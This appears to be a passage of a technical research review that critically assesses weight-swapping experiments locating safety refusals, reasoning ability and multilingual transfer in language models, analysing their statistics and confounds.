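Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied parts of two safety-trained models into base models and counted the refusals that transferred. On their largest set of prompts, copying the MLP weights transferred 61 refusals out of 100, while copying the attention weights transferred only 8. But the MLP swap also copied about seven times as many weights, and it made the base model refuse harmless requests too. The experiments give good evidence that different parts of a model depend on each other to produce refusals, but much weaker evidence that refusal is concentrated in a few layers.

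### Two model pairs and the prompts they disagree on

The first pair is RealSafe-R1-7B and its parent, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model with 28 layers. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RealSafe-R1*, made the safety-trained version by fine-tuning the parent on 15,000 examples of refusals to harmful requests. The second pair is saferlhf_ultra_sft and Llama-3.1-8B, which have 32 layers each.

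In the second pair, Zong and colleagues mention that saferlhf_ultra_sft started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but they put its weights into the pre-trained model, which had no instruction tuning. The weight difference therefore includes everything Meta did to turn that model into an assistant. In *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025), the Instruct model already refused 79% of harmful prompts, so much of the refusal in this pair may come from Meta's training. Using the Instruct model as the recipient would isolate the later safety training.

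For each test, Zong and colleagues kept only prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the base answered. They took up to 30 harmful prompts from each of three benchmarks: AdvBench, TwinPrompt and SGXSTest. TwinPrompt and SGXSTest pair each harmful prompt with a similar harmless one. The SGXSTest prompts come from *WalledEval* (2024) and are set in Singaporean culture. The researchers later repeated the main tests on the first pair of models with 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. They read every answer themselves and counted only explicit refusals.

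This selection sets the base model's refusal rate at zero and the safety-trained model's at 100%, so a hybrid's refusal rate equals its recovery. But it hides any harm the swap does on other prompts. For example, a hybrid might answer harmful requests that the base model refuses, and the selection excludes those requests.

The models also sampled their answers at random (at temperature 0.6), so the same model can refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. Larsen ran harmful prompts five times at temperature 0.7 and found that the label changed at least once for 17% of them in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 20% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Some prompts probably passed the filter because the base model happened to answer them, and it might refuse a few of these on a second try without any new weights. Zong and colleagues report no such rerun, so one or two refusals out of 30 are very weak evidence that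 the new weights had an effect.

### MLP weights against attention weights

The table shows the results for the first pair on the larger prompt set. The layer-range swaps include both attention and MLP weights.

| Weights from the safety-trained model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| First five layers | 8 | 0 |
| Middle five layers | 8 | 0 |
| Last five layers | 8 | 0 |
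| First half of the layers | 24 | 4 |
| Second half of the layers | 44 | 7 |
| Attention in all layers | 8 | 2 |
| MLPs in all layers | 61 | 33 |

MLP weights also moved more refusals than attention weights on all the smaller sets. In the first pair, they moved 19, 17 and 27 out of 30 on TwinPrompt, SGXSTest and AdvBench, compared with 5, 2 and 10 for attention. In the second pair, the figures were 21, 4 and 17 for MLPs and 5, 0 and 0 for attention.

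However, the MLP swap moves 6.9 times as many weights as the attention swap in the first pair and 4.2 times as many in the second, based on the layer sizes listed in *Reviser* (2026) for Qwen2.5-7B and in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). In the first pair, the MLP swap also moved 7.6 times as many refusals on the 100 prompts, which is close to what one would expect if the kind of weight made no difference.

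Zong and colleagues also divided the MLPs into blocks of four layers and swapped them one at a time. These swaps allow a better comparison with attention because the weight counts are similar. In the first pair, one such block has 815 million weights, and the attention matrices of all 28 layers together have 822 million.

| Test (first pair) | All attention | Average MLP block | Best MLP block |
|---|---|---|---|
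| TwinPrompt, 30 prompts | 5 | 3.6 | 7 |
| SGXSTest, 30 prompts | 2 | 2.4 | 3 |
| AdvBench, 30 prompts | 10 | 6.7 | 10 |
| Larger set, 100 prompts | 8 | 7 to 8 | 13 |

With the number of weights matched, swapping attention moves about as many refusals as swapping an average MLP block. The match is still rough, because the attention swap covers the whole network while the block covers only part of it, and training may have changed one kind of weight more than the other. But the evidence now favours MLPs only slightly. It supports the claim that swapping all the MLPs moves more refusals than swapping all the attention, but it doesn't show that an MLP weight matters more than an attention weight.

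Zong and colleagues never reverted parts of a safety-trained model to their base values, but the identity between recovery and reversion loss lets us estimate the effect. The hybrid with all the new MLPs refuses 61 of the 100 prompts, so reverting everything else (attention, embeddings and normalisation weights) would remove up to 39 of the safety-trained model's refusals. The true loss is probably a little smaller, because the safety-trained model would not refuse all 100 again on a second run. Swapping in the new attention weights alone recovered only 8 refusals. The other 31 need changes in both MLPs and attention, or in the embeddings and normalisation weights, which neither swap included. In the second pair on SGXSTest, 26 of the 30 refusals appear in neither swap.

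### Adding blocks one at a time

Seven MLP blocks can be combined in 128 ways. Zong and colleagues used a greedy search, which needs only 28 hybrids. It puts each of the safety-trained model's blocks into the base model on its own and keeps the one that produces the most refusals. It then adds the remaining blocks one at a time, choosing the best at each step in the same way. If two blocks produce equally many refusals, the search picks the one that gives more answers that are safe in some other way.

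This is how the search went on the 100 harmful prompts:

| Layers added | Refusals when swapped alone | Change in refusals when added | Total refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–11 | 13 | +13 | 13 |
| 16–19 | 4 to 7 | +16 | 29 |
| 20–23 | 11 | +13 | 42 |
| 24–27 | 7 | +10 | 52 |
| 4–7 | 8 | +2 | 54 |
| 12–15 | 4 to 7 | +10 | 64 |
| 0–3 | 4 to 7 | −3 | 61 |

The blocks interact. Layers 16 to 19 add more than twice as many refusals as they produced alone, while layers 4 to 7 add only a quarter as many. If the blocks acted independently, each would add about as many as it produced alone.

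The second pair shows this more clearly, since single swaps reveal hardly any of its refusal. On TwinPrompt, swapping the pair's eight MLP blocks one at a time produced 3 refusals in total, while swapping them together produced 21. On AdvBench, the figures were 1 and 17.

Because blocks interact, the order in which the search adds them is also a poor ranking of how much they matter. Layers 20 to 23 of the second pair produced no refusals alone, and on TwinPrompt the search added them last. Adding them raised the total from 12 to 21, the largest gain of any block. A greedy search can't account for this because it scores each block only by its effect on the hybrid built so far. On SGXSTest, adding the same layers to six other blocks cut the total from 8 to 4.

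Zong and colleagues focus mostly on the drops, such as the one from 64 to 61 when the last block is added, and conclude that some blocks interfere with others and that a subset can work better than all seven. This is possible if blocks interact, but a difference of three prompts in 100 is too small to show that it happens. The hybrid with all seven blocks is the same model whatever order they were added in, yet in the results for three different orders it refused 3, 3 and 6 of 30 harmless prompts from OR-Bench.

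The search also tends to select lucky results. It chose the six-block hybrid, with 64 refusals, because it refused more than the only other candidate, while the seven-block hybrid had no competitor, so some drop at the end is to be expected even if the last block has no effect. Larger drops occurred on the smaller sets, from 24 to 19 on TwinPrompt in the first pair and from 8 to 4 on SGXSTest in the second, and five of the six searches had at least one. Interference between blocks is plausible, but establishing it would require repeated runs of the same hybrids.

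### The case for layers 8 to 11

The search picked layers 8 to 11 first for both pairs on all three benchmarks, and again on the 100 prompts. Zong and colleagues conclude that refusal is concentrated in those layers.

The margins behind these choices are tiny. In the first pair, the block led the next best by 7 refusals to 6 on TwinPrompt and 10 to 9 on AdvBench. In the second pair, it led by 2 to 1 and 1 to 0. On SGXSTest, it did not lead on refusals, because five of the seven blocks tied at three in the first pair and all eight tied at zero in the second. The choice in both pairs therefore depended on the count of other safe answers. On the 100 prompts, the block led by 13 to 11.

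Still, the same block came first or tied for first in all seven searches, which would be surprising if all blocks were equally good. It may well be slightly better than the others, at least in the first pair of models. But the searches cover only two pairs, so they are not seven independent confirmations.

Even the best single block contains far less than half of the behaviour. In the first pair, layers 8 to 11 hold a seventh of the MLP weights and recover 13% of the refusals. The half of the network that includes these layers moved 24 refusals, and the other half moved 44. In the second pair, the first half moved 18 refusals on TwinPrompt and the second half moved none.

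Zong and colleagues also singled out layer 8 within the block, but the refusal counts were erratic. On SGXSTest, layer 8 alone produced five refusals, layers 8 and 10 together none, and the whole block three.

Resetting layers 8 to 11 of the safety-trained model to their base values would test the claim more directly. If refusal is concentrated in those layers, it should drop sharply, and resetting any other block of the same size should reduce it much less.

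### Refusing harmless requests

A model can refuse every harmful request by refusing everything, so a swap that restores refusals also has to be tested on harmless prompts. With the full MLP swap, the hybrid refused 33 of the 100 harmless prompts. Zong and colleagues chose harmless prompts that the safety-trained model had wrongly refused, so this figure does not measure how often the hybrid would refuse ordinary requests.

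Zhang and colleagues tested the safety-trained model on XSTest, which contains safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as questions with violent-sounding words. The model fully refused 89% of the safe prompts, while its parent refused 8%, perhaps because its safety training contained only requests that it should refuse.

We can roughly estimate what the hybrid gained by assuming that it recovers the same shares of the increase in refusals on XSTest, 61% for unsafe prompts and 33% for safe ones.

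| Model | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 35.5% | 8.4% |
| Hybrid with all MLPs (estimate) | 74% | 35% |
| Safety-trained | 98.0% | 88.8% |

On these figures, the hybrid would distinguish unsafe from safe prompts better than either model. A harmful request probably pushes the model towards refusal more strongly than a harmless one that sounds alarming. If so, weakening the push in any way would remove the mistaken refusals first. The result therefore doesn't show that the MLPs contain the useful part of the training and the other weights contain the mistakes. Adding the whole weight difference at reduced strength would show whether choosing the MLPs does more than weaken the push.

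The search results don't show whether moving six blocks works better than moving seven. Refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1 with one block to 2, 7, 14, 18, 23 and finally 33 with all seven. The reported counts for six blocks are 64 harmful prompts refused and 23 harmless ones, compared with 61 and 33 for seven. But Zong and colleagues list a different block order for the harmless prompts, so the 64 and the 23 seem to come from different hybrids. Only the figures for one block and for all seven certainly describe the same model.

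The smaller TwinPrompt test used one order for both kinds of prompt. The model refused 21 harmful and 5 harmless prompts with five blocks moved, 24 and 9 with six, and 19 and 11 with all seven. Moving five or six blocks was therefore better on both counts than moving all seven. This is the best evidence that choosing blocks can improve the trade-off, although the search chose them using the same harmful prompts it was scored on.

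In the second pair, the full MLP swap produced no refusals of harmless prompts on TwinPrompt, but only five harmless prompts passed the filter. Zong and colleagues suggest that this donor's refusals are more selective. On SGXSTest, however, the same swapped model refused harmless prompts about as often as harmful ones (3 of 18 and 4 of 30).

Other work disagrees on whether the two kinds of refusal can be separated in the weights. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) found the directions in which safety training had changed the weights most. They then fine-tuned the safety-trained models further, on either maths problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new change that lay along those directions. This made the models better at maths or more harmful, depending on the data, and in both cases the effect was larger than from keeping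 an equal share along random directions. Any change along these directions therefore seems to have a large effect, so they don't appear to be reserved for safety. The test covers only linear directions, so selecting blocks could still separate the two kinds of refusal better.

Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, report a more favourable result with chat models that had lost some of their refusals after fine-tuning for medicine, law or finance. They wrote the original model's refusal direction into the part of the weights most active on harmful prompts, instead of swapping weights. This restored refusals with a negligible change in false refusals. The source of the refusals may explain much of the contrast with the MLP swap, because these refusal directions came from widely used chat models,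 while RealSafe-R1-7B refuses most requests that merely sound unsafe.

### Brittle safety training

Fine-tuning a model on a little harmful data, or even on harmless data, can undo much of its safety training. Zong and colleagues suggest that this happens because refusal depends mostly on a small part of the weights, so changing that part greatly weakens refusal.

Their swaps don't support this explanation well. The MLPs carry most of the refusal, but they also make up 87% of the attention and MLP weights in the first pair. Layers 8 to 11 are a small part of the model, but they carry only a little more of the refusal than other blocks.

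The results better fit the explanation that refusal depends on changes in many places working together. In the first pair, attention makes up only 13% of the attention and MLP weights, and moving the safety-trained attention weights into the base has little effect. Yet the safety-trained model would lose up to 39 of 100 refusals if its attention, embedding and normalisation weights were reverted. A behaviour like this can be fragile without being concentrated anywhere, because damage to one part also disables what the other parts contribute. These results don't show whether ordinary fine-tuning does this kind of damage, since it doesn't set weights back to their base values.

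Swapping weights can still help repair a model, even if it doesn't find where refusal is stored. In *NLSR* (2024), Yi, Zheng and colleagues made a version of a safety-trained model that exaggerated the effect of its safety training. They then copied the weights that seemed most important for safety from this version into models that had been fine-tuned on partly harmful data. The share of unsafe answers fell from 61% to 23% on average, and accuracy on the models' main task, judging sentiment, stayed at about 95%.

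But the weights chosen for such a repair depend heavily on the data used to find them. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, repeated the selection step of this method with ten different sets of harmful prompts. Of the weights selected with at least one set, 39% were selected with all ten in Llama-3-8B, but only 1% in Mistral-7B. A method that selects whole neurons was more stable, with a ten-way overlap of 48–62%. That is far above chance, but it fell to 14–19% when Li and colleagues removed neurons that also mattered for ordinary requests. They could not reproduce an earlier result that located safety in a few consecutive layers.

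*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) found that researchers cannot necessarily protect refusal in the same place where they can restore it. A defence that freezes the important weights during fine-tuning needs a location that stays important when the training data changes, whereas a successful repair does not.

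## Reasoning: swaps that point to different modules and layers

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing, sometimes for thousands of words, before they answer. Several groups have compared these models with the models they started from to find which weights carry this ability. Their answers include the attention output matrices, the MLPs, the weights with the smallest gradients and the middle layers. These answers conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments tested different things, and some did not test where reasoning is located.

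### The case for the attention output matrix

Shao and Wu (2025), in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, argue that reasoning depends mainly on the attention output matrices, the W_O in the formula for an attention head. They first measured how much the weights of each reasoning model differed from those of its base. The reasoning models were Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning examples from its larger model R1. For every type of matrix in every layer, Shao and Wu calculated the L2 norm of the weight difference, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

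In the pairs with 14 and 32 billion parameters, this number was at least twice as large for the output matrices as for any other type. In the 32-billion pair, each of the three types of MLP matrix has about five times as many weights as the output matrices, so the average output weight changed far more than the average MLP weight. In the smallest pair, with 1.5 billion parameters, the output matrices had the second-largest number.

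Shao and Wu then swapped one type of module at a time from the smallest reasoning model into its base, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They tested each hybrid on AIME 2024, a set of 30 questions from a US mathematics competition for school students, and sorted the results into four levels. At level I the model writes nonsense, and at level II it writes normal sentences unrelated to the task. At level III the text is relevant but the model fails on hard problems, and at level IV it mostly reasons correctly. They expected every hybrid to be at level I or II.

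| Weights from the reasoning model | AIME questions solved | Average answer length (tokens) | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2,421 | |
| Attention output matrices | 6 | 5,418 | IV on several questions |
| Query, key and value matrices | 0 | 2,058 | III |
| MLPs | 0 | 15,532 | I |
| All | 7 | 11,892 | |

The output matrices have a recovery of 4/5, or 80%. Some of this may be luck, since it amounts to only four questions, but the answers also more than doubled in length, which is less likely to be chance.

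The MLP result shows only that the new MLPs don't work with the old attention weights. When asked how long a walk would take, that hybrid repeated words about walking and speed until it reached the length limit. Since it couldn't write a sentence, we can't tell from this test whether its new weights contain any reasoning ability. A better test would start from the reasoning model and reset only its output matrices to their base values. If those matrices carry most of the ability, the model should drop to about two correct answers while still writing normally.

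The 80% figure comes from one small pair of models, and the finding also failed to carry over to the next size up. In the 7B pair, swapping the output matrices made answers longer but brought no notable gain on hard maths problems. Shao and Wu suspected a mismatch in the normalisation weights, but the hybrid still failed to reason well when they swapped those too.

For larger models they ran a different experiment, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions with part of the network frozen. They always trained the embeddings, the normalisation weights and the final matrix that scores the next token, because training failed to converge otherwise. MATH500 consists of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond of graduate-level science questions.

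| Other weights trained | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning at all | 16.7% | 83.6% | 48.5% |
| None | 20.0% | 75.6% | 44.4% |
| Attention output matrices | 36.7% | 89.0% | 52.0% |
| All attention matrices | 30.0% | 88.6% | 52.5% |
| Everything | 36.7% | 90.6% | 59.1% |

Training the output matrices alone gave all of the gain from full fine-tuning on AIME, 77% of it on MATH500 and 33% on GPQA Diamond. The shares were similar for the 14B version of the model. So the output matrices have enough capacity to learn much of what full fine-tuning learns from 1,000 examples. But Shao and Wu didn't train the MLPs alone, or any other part of similar size, so the table can't establish that the output matrices are better suited to this than other weights. Adewuyi and colleagues found that training a random 1% of the weights was usually enough to learn a maths skill,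 which is a reason to doubt that they are.

Shao and Wu also set one type of matrix at a time to zero in layers 5 to 30 of Qwen2.5-32B and looked at the model's replies in a sample conversation. The replies still made sense without the output matrices, but were nonsense without the query, key or MLP matrices. They conjecture that the output matrices handle reasoning while the other modules handle conversation. This doesn't follow, because setting the output matrices to zero removes everything that attention adds in those layers, including whatever the queries and keys contribute. If the model can hold a conversation without any of that, it doesn't need the queries and keys in those layers either. Setting them to zero is probably worse because attention then weights every earlier token equally, and adding a meaningless average does more damage than adding nothing.

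### The case for the MLPs

In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) kept the weight difference tiny from the start instead of searching a large one for the part that matters. They trained a rank-1 adapter, the lowest rank possible, on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with 1,000 of R1's solutions. The adapter changes all seven matrices in each of the 64 layers, so it has 448 separate parts, but it has less than 0.03% as many weights as the model.

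This was enough for most of the gain. On AIME 2024, the base model scored 23.3%, the adapter 50.0% and a fully fine-tuned model 60.0%. The adapter thus closed 73% of the gap on AIME, and it closed 86% on MATH500 and 90% on GPQA Diamond. (These figures are not recoveries in the strict sense, because Ward and colleagues trained the adapter separately and did not take its weights from the fully fine-tuned model.)

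Removing all the attention parts of the adapter lowered the model's scores, but it still beat the base model, so the MLP changes produce part of the gain by themselves. Removing all the MLP parts lowered the scores steeply, and on one of the three benchmarks the model did worse than the base. This version is the base model plus only the attention changes, so those changes achieve little on their own and do harm on that benchmark.

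Going by the model's dimensions, the MLP parts have about three times as many weights as the attention parts, because MLP matrices are larger. This imbalance is less of a problem than in the refusal experiments, where the MLP swap copied whole matrices. Here, each part can only add a multiple of one fixed direction to its matrix's output, and there are more attention parts (256) than MLP parts (192).

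Ward and colleagues also removed the parts one at a time and measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed, using the KL divergence. Layers 44, 45, 46 and 62 had the largest effects, and the gate matrices of the MLPs mattered most on average. These results are weaker evidence about reasoning than the benchmark scores, because the KL divergence counts any change in the predicted words, including changes of style, and layer 62 is close enough to the end to affect the output directly.

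The finding that reasoning sits in attention and the finding that it sits in the MLPs can both be true of the same 32B model, which both groups fine-tuned on very similar sets of 1,000 solutions. In the freezing experiment, Shao and Wu let only the output matrices in attention change, and showed that a model can learn much of the skill there. When every matrix could change a little, removing parts of the adapter showed that most of what mattered in that particular model had ended up in the MLPs.

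The two groups' scores also show how much AIME results depend on the test set-up. The same base model solved 5 of the 30 questions in Shao and Wu's test and 7 in Ward and colleagues' test, and the two groups' fully fine-tuned versions solved 11 and 18, respectively.

### Weights with small gradients

In *ReasonAny*, Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026) set out to merge a reasoning model with a model specialised in safety, medicine or finance. Existing merging methods often damaged both abilities, and Yang and colleagues looked for the cause in how those methods pick important weights. These methods commonly keep the weights with the largest gradients, meaning those where a small change would affect the loss most. Yang and colleagues claim that, for reasoning, the weights with the smallest gradients should be kept instead.

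Their evidence is a masked graft that selects weights by average gradient size on reasoning examples. They grafted updates into Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. Adding the 10% of updates with the lowest gradients gave a score of 83.18%, close to the reasoning model's 87.23%. Adding a smaller share of the low-gradient updates gave 70.79%, and adding the updates with the highest gradients made the model collapse. The pattern was the same for a 14B Qwen model and an 8B Llama model.

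The experiment may be sorting weights by how safely they can be changed in isolation, which is a simpler explanation than reasoning being stored in low-gradient weights. A small gradient means that changing the weight barely affects the loss, so updating only such weights should leave the base model working much as before. The Qwen2.5 models can already do school maths. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with extra safety training but no reasoning training scored 69.42% on GSM8K. The high-gradient updates change sensitive weights without the other changes they were trained alongside, so it is unsurprising that they break the model. Grafting a random 10% would help to decide between the two explanations.

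Harder questions help show whether a merge has added an ability or only preserved one. When Yang and colleagues left the selected safety weights out of one merge, the resulting model scored 86.13% on GSM8K, almost level with the reasoning model. But it solved only 5 of the 30 AIME questions, while the reasoning model solved 18 and the safety-trained model 4. The low-gradient updates seem to have transferred hardly any of the ability that distinguishes a reasoning model. The complete merge, which also included the safety weights, solved 10. Safety training would not normally be expected to improve competition maths, so either the two sets of weights interact or the five-question difference is mostly noise.

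Another problem with the 7B result is the choice of base model. Yang and colleagues subtracted the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, but according to Shao and Wu, DeepSeek's 7B reasoning model started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. If so, the weight difference also includes the mathematical training that separates the two Qwen models, which may account for some of the 83.18%. The 14B pair doesn't have this mismatch.

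Yang and colleagues also point out that reasoning models have smaller gradients on reasoning text than ordinary models do. Fine-tuning reduces the loss on its training data, and gradients shrink as a model approaches a minimum. Small gradients are therefore a sign that training worked, but they don't show which parts of the network it changed.

Their ranking also ignores how much each weight changed, which the learned masks for fine-tuned skills and the component scores in Weight Patching take into account. A weight with a small gradient can still matter if it changed a lot.

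### Swapping a range of layers

Other researchers swap whole layers, usually consecutive ones. The method became known through work on languages. In *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024) wanted a model that could do maths in languages with hardly any maths training data. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on English maths word problems and another on general instructions in Swahili, Telugu, Bengali or Japanese. They then replaced the maths model's first few and last few layers with those of the language model.

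Bandarkar and colleagues got the idea from a reversion test. They reset the first five and last two of the maths model's 32 layers to base, and the model kept its improvement in maths. This is weaker evidence for the middle layers than it sounds, because fine-tuning had barely changed the first half of the network, and resetting weights that hardly moved should not hurt performance. They also tried keeping only the largest updates, regardless of layer, and needed 70–80% of the weights to preserve the gain. Resetting seven of 32 layers keeps 78% of the layers, so choosing by location let them reset no more of the model than choosing by size.

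The hybrids did help in the weaker languages. The table gives average scores on MGSM, a translated subset of GSM8K, with the standard choice of layers.

| Language | Base model | Language model | Maths model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 24.8% | 24.7% | 29.5% | 32.4% |
| Telugu | 12.0% | 20.0% | 20.1% | 22.7% |
| Bengali | 29.2% | 33.5% | 38.3% | 37.1% |
| Japanese | 33.6% | 35.9% | 42.7% | 38.5% |

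In Swahili and Telugu, the hybrid beat both models it came from. In Bengali and Japanese, the maths model did better without any swap, although the Bengali hybrid was slightly ahead with other choices of layers.

Bandarkar and Peng (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs*, ran the reversion test in both directions on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on English maths raised their average score on English MGSM from 78.4% to 80.1%. The score was 79.8% with the first eight and last four layers reset to their base weights, and 78.9% with the middle layers reset instead. The middle layers therefore have a recovery of 82% and the outer layers 29%, and by the identity, the middle layers have a reversion loss of 71%. These shares are unreliable because the entire gain was only 1.7 points, but they fit the idea that the middle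 layers matter more.

They also compared resetting layers after training with freezing the same layers during training. Resetting did as well or slightly better in every case. Training only the outer layers gave 78.2%, a little below the base model, while training all the layers and then resetting the middle ones gave 78.9%. The differences are small, but they are another sign that freezing and swapping don't measure the same thing.

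### Moving an English reasoner's middle layers

These early hybrids wrote short solutions. Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026) applied the method to models that reason at length in *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*. Most open reasoning models reason in English regardless of the question's language, and training them to reason in French or Swahili tends to make them perform worse.

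Lasbordes and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers, on about 10 billion tokens per language. For each of five languages, they trained two models on the same questions and answers. One reasons in that language, and the other reasons in English and answers in the language of the question. They also trained a purely English model. Reasoning in the native language lowered average scores by 1.9 to 3.5 points across five benchmarks in maths, science, general knowledge and code.

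They then copied layers 13 to 22 of the English-reasoning model into each native-language model. The last two columns show how much of the gap between the two models the swap closed, first on all five benchmarks and then on AIME 2024 and 2025 alone.

| Language | Native reasoning | After the swap | Reasoning in English | Gap closed, all | Gap closed, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 72.4% | 74.7% | 75.0% | 89% | 48% |
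| German | 72.6% | 75.2% | 75.7% | 83% | 50% |
| Spanish | 72.4% | 74.8% | 74.3% | 125% | 46% |
| Chinese | 70.8% | 71.6% | 73.9% | 27% | 25% |
| Swahili | 67.0% | 69.1% | 70.5% | 60% | 22% |

The models kept reasoning in their native language. The averages cover 10 to 30 runs per benchmark, so the gains are unlikely to be sampling noise. The gains are smaller where reasoning matters most. On AIME, which has the largest gap between native and English reasoning, the swap closed at most half of that gap. In French, the score rose most on MGSM, the easiest of the maths tests.

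The best evidence that these layers carry something specific comes from swaps with other donors. Copying layers 13 to 22 of the Chinese or German model into the French one gave scores of 72.3% and 72.1% respectively, compared with 72.4% without a swap. The gain therefore depends on using the English model as the donor, and mixing two models is not enough to produce it.

The English model scores only 38.0% on the Swahili benchmarks, while the model that received its layers scores 67.0%. Because the donor is worse than the recipient, recovery is not a meaningful measure here. The donor's middle layers still helped, apparently because the donor's weakness is in reading Swahili, and the recipient's outer layers handle that. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that some of what a model learns about solving problems doesn't depend on language.

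Lasbordes and colleagues chose the range of layers by trying ten-layer windows on the French model. Swapping only early layers transferred little, and any window that reached beyond layer 22 made the model switch to English. In Chinese, even swapping layers 13 to 22 made about 60% of the answers switch, so they used layers 13 to 20. They picked the French and Chinese windows on the same benchmarks they used for the final scores, which may have slightly inflated those two results. The German, Spanish and Swahili results are a fairer test because they reused the French window without any tuning.

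In a partial repeat with SmolLM3, a 3B model, the swap closed about three quarters of the French gap. Most of the improvement came from MGSM and general knowledge, while the AIME score rose by less than one point.

### Large changes with little effect

Shao and Wu treated the size of the weight change as a clue to which parts of a model carry reasoning. The clearest evidence against this comes from the code-writing experiment in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, described at the start of the report. Layers 24 to 31 of 64 carried about half of the shift in timeouts, although the weight changes were spread almost evenly. The two checkpoints came from a set of copies of a 32B model trained with different rewards. Some copies were rewarded for passing only the tests with small inputs, while others had to pass tests with large inputs as well. The first kind learned to write simple programs that often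 ran out of time, and the second wrote faster programs that were more often wrong. Both solved about the same number of hard problems.

The weight change between two such copies was also spread over many directions. The ten largest directions in each layer, out of thousands, made up only 10% to 19% of the total change.

Besides swapping blocks of layers, the researchers built hybrids that took all layers below a cut from one copy and all layers above it from the other. Moving the cut through the first or last quarter of the network changed the number of timeouts by fewer than six. Every hybrid still solved between 32.8% and 37.4% of the problems, so there is no need to worry that the timeouts came from parts that didn't fit together.

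In Shao and Wu's results for the 7B pair, the output matrices again changed more than any other type, but swapping them brought no notable gain.

Size is a poor guide partly because it depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. If one doubles an attention head's W_V and halves its W_O in both the base and the reasoning model, both models behave as before, because only the product of the two matrices matters. But the distance between the two models' output matrices halves, and the distance between their value matrices doubles. A ranking of matrices by L2 norm can therefore change even though the models' behaviour doesn't. Shao and Wu also measured each change relative to the weight's original value, which avoids this problem. The output matrices stood out there too. Their relative changes formed two peaks, while those of every other type formed a single peak around zero. The output matrices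 do seem to change in an unusual way, but these measurements don't show what effect the change has.

The effect also depends on what passes through the weights. A changed matrix adds x · Δ to its old output, so even a large change has no effect if the inputs x never point in the directions that Δ alters, or if later layers don't use the result. Two updates of the same size can also point in different directions. In Lasbordes and colleagues' six models, the updates were about equally large in all layers, but they were far more similar across languages in layers 13 to 22 (average cosine similarity of about 0.6) than near either end. That similarity drew attention to these layers, and comparing the sizes of the updates would not have revealed it.

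### Why the answers differ

A claim about modules and a claim about layers needn't conflict. Layers 13 to 22 of Qwen3-8B contain both attention output matrices and MLPs, and Lasbordes and colleagues swapped them together, so their result is compatible with both Shao and Wu's hypothesis and Ward and colleagues' finding. Swapping only the attention weights in those layers, and then only the MLPs, would connect the findings about layers with those about modules.

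Shao and Wu moved weights from a reasoning model into one that could hardly reason, whereas Lasbordes and colleagues' models could all reason, as could both models in the code experiment. Swapping weights between two models that can both reason can only show what makes one better or faster than the other. The middle layers may give an English reasoner its advantage over a French one even if neither does most of its reasoning there.

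The results also depend on how much the two models' weights differ. Ward and colleagues removed every attention part of their adapter and the model still beat the base, because each part had changed so little. DeepSeek's reasoning models were trained much more heavily, and their new MLPs no longer worked with the old attention weights. *The Thinking Spectrum* found the same fragility when it dropped a random half of the weight difference between such a pair of models. In pairs like these, a swap mostly identifies the parts that still work with the recipient's other weights. This may partly explain why swapping the output matrices succeeded, since it changes what attention adds to the residual stream but not the attention pattern in the same layer.

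The measures differ too. GSM8K hardly distinguishes a reasoning model from a good ordinary one, timeouts depend on how a program solves a problem, and KL divergence counts every change in wording. AIME comes closest to measuring what people mean by reasoning in these models, but it has only 30 questions, so a few lucky answers can look like a real effect.

Answer length makes these results harder to interpret. A reasoning model reads its own earlier text as it writes, so a swap that only makes it write more gives it more chances to check its steps and correct mistakes. Its score could then rise even if the new weights contain no skill at mathematics. Swapping the output matrices more than doubled the length of the 1.5B model's answers. It also made the 7B model's answers longer, but no better. The matrices may carry the habit of writing at length, which helps the 1.5B model but not the 7B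 model. One test would be to make the unmodified 1.5B model continue for as long as the hybrid does, for instance by adding "Wait" whenever it tries to stop. This would show how many of the four extra questions come from length alone.

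## Training checkpoints: moving a mature attention head into an early model

The two checkpoints in a swap can also come from a single training run. The later checkpoint is the earlier one after more training, so their weights correspond position by position, as they do between a base model and its fine-tuned version. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, used such pairs to study how language models learn to pick the right name in a sentence. They moved one attention head's weights from a checkpoint at the end of training into one from the first 2%. This closed 35% to 68% of the gap between the two checkpoints, depending on the size of the model.

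### Resetting layers to their starting values

Before large language models were common, researchers did similar experiments in the other direction, putting early weights into a trained model. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, trained image classifiers, reset one layer at a time to its random starting values, and tested the network without retraining it. This is a reversion test with the untrained network as the base model. They called a layer "critical" if the reset ruined performance and "ambient" if it made little difference.

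In a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits, only the first layer was critical. The other layers worked almost as well with their starting values. But replacing any layer's weights with new random values reduced accuracy to chance, presumably because the rest of the network had adapted to the original values during training. How far a layer's weights moved during training did not predict whether the layer was critical.

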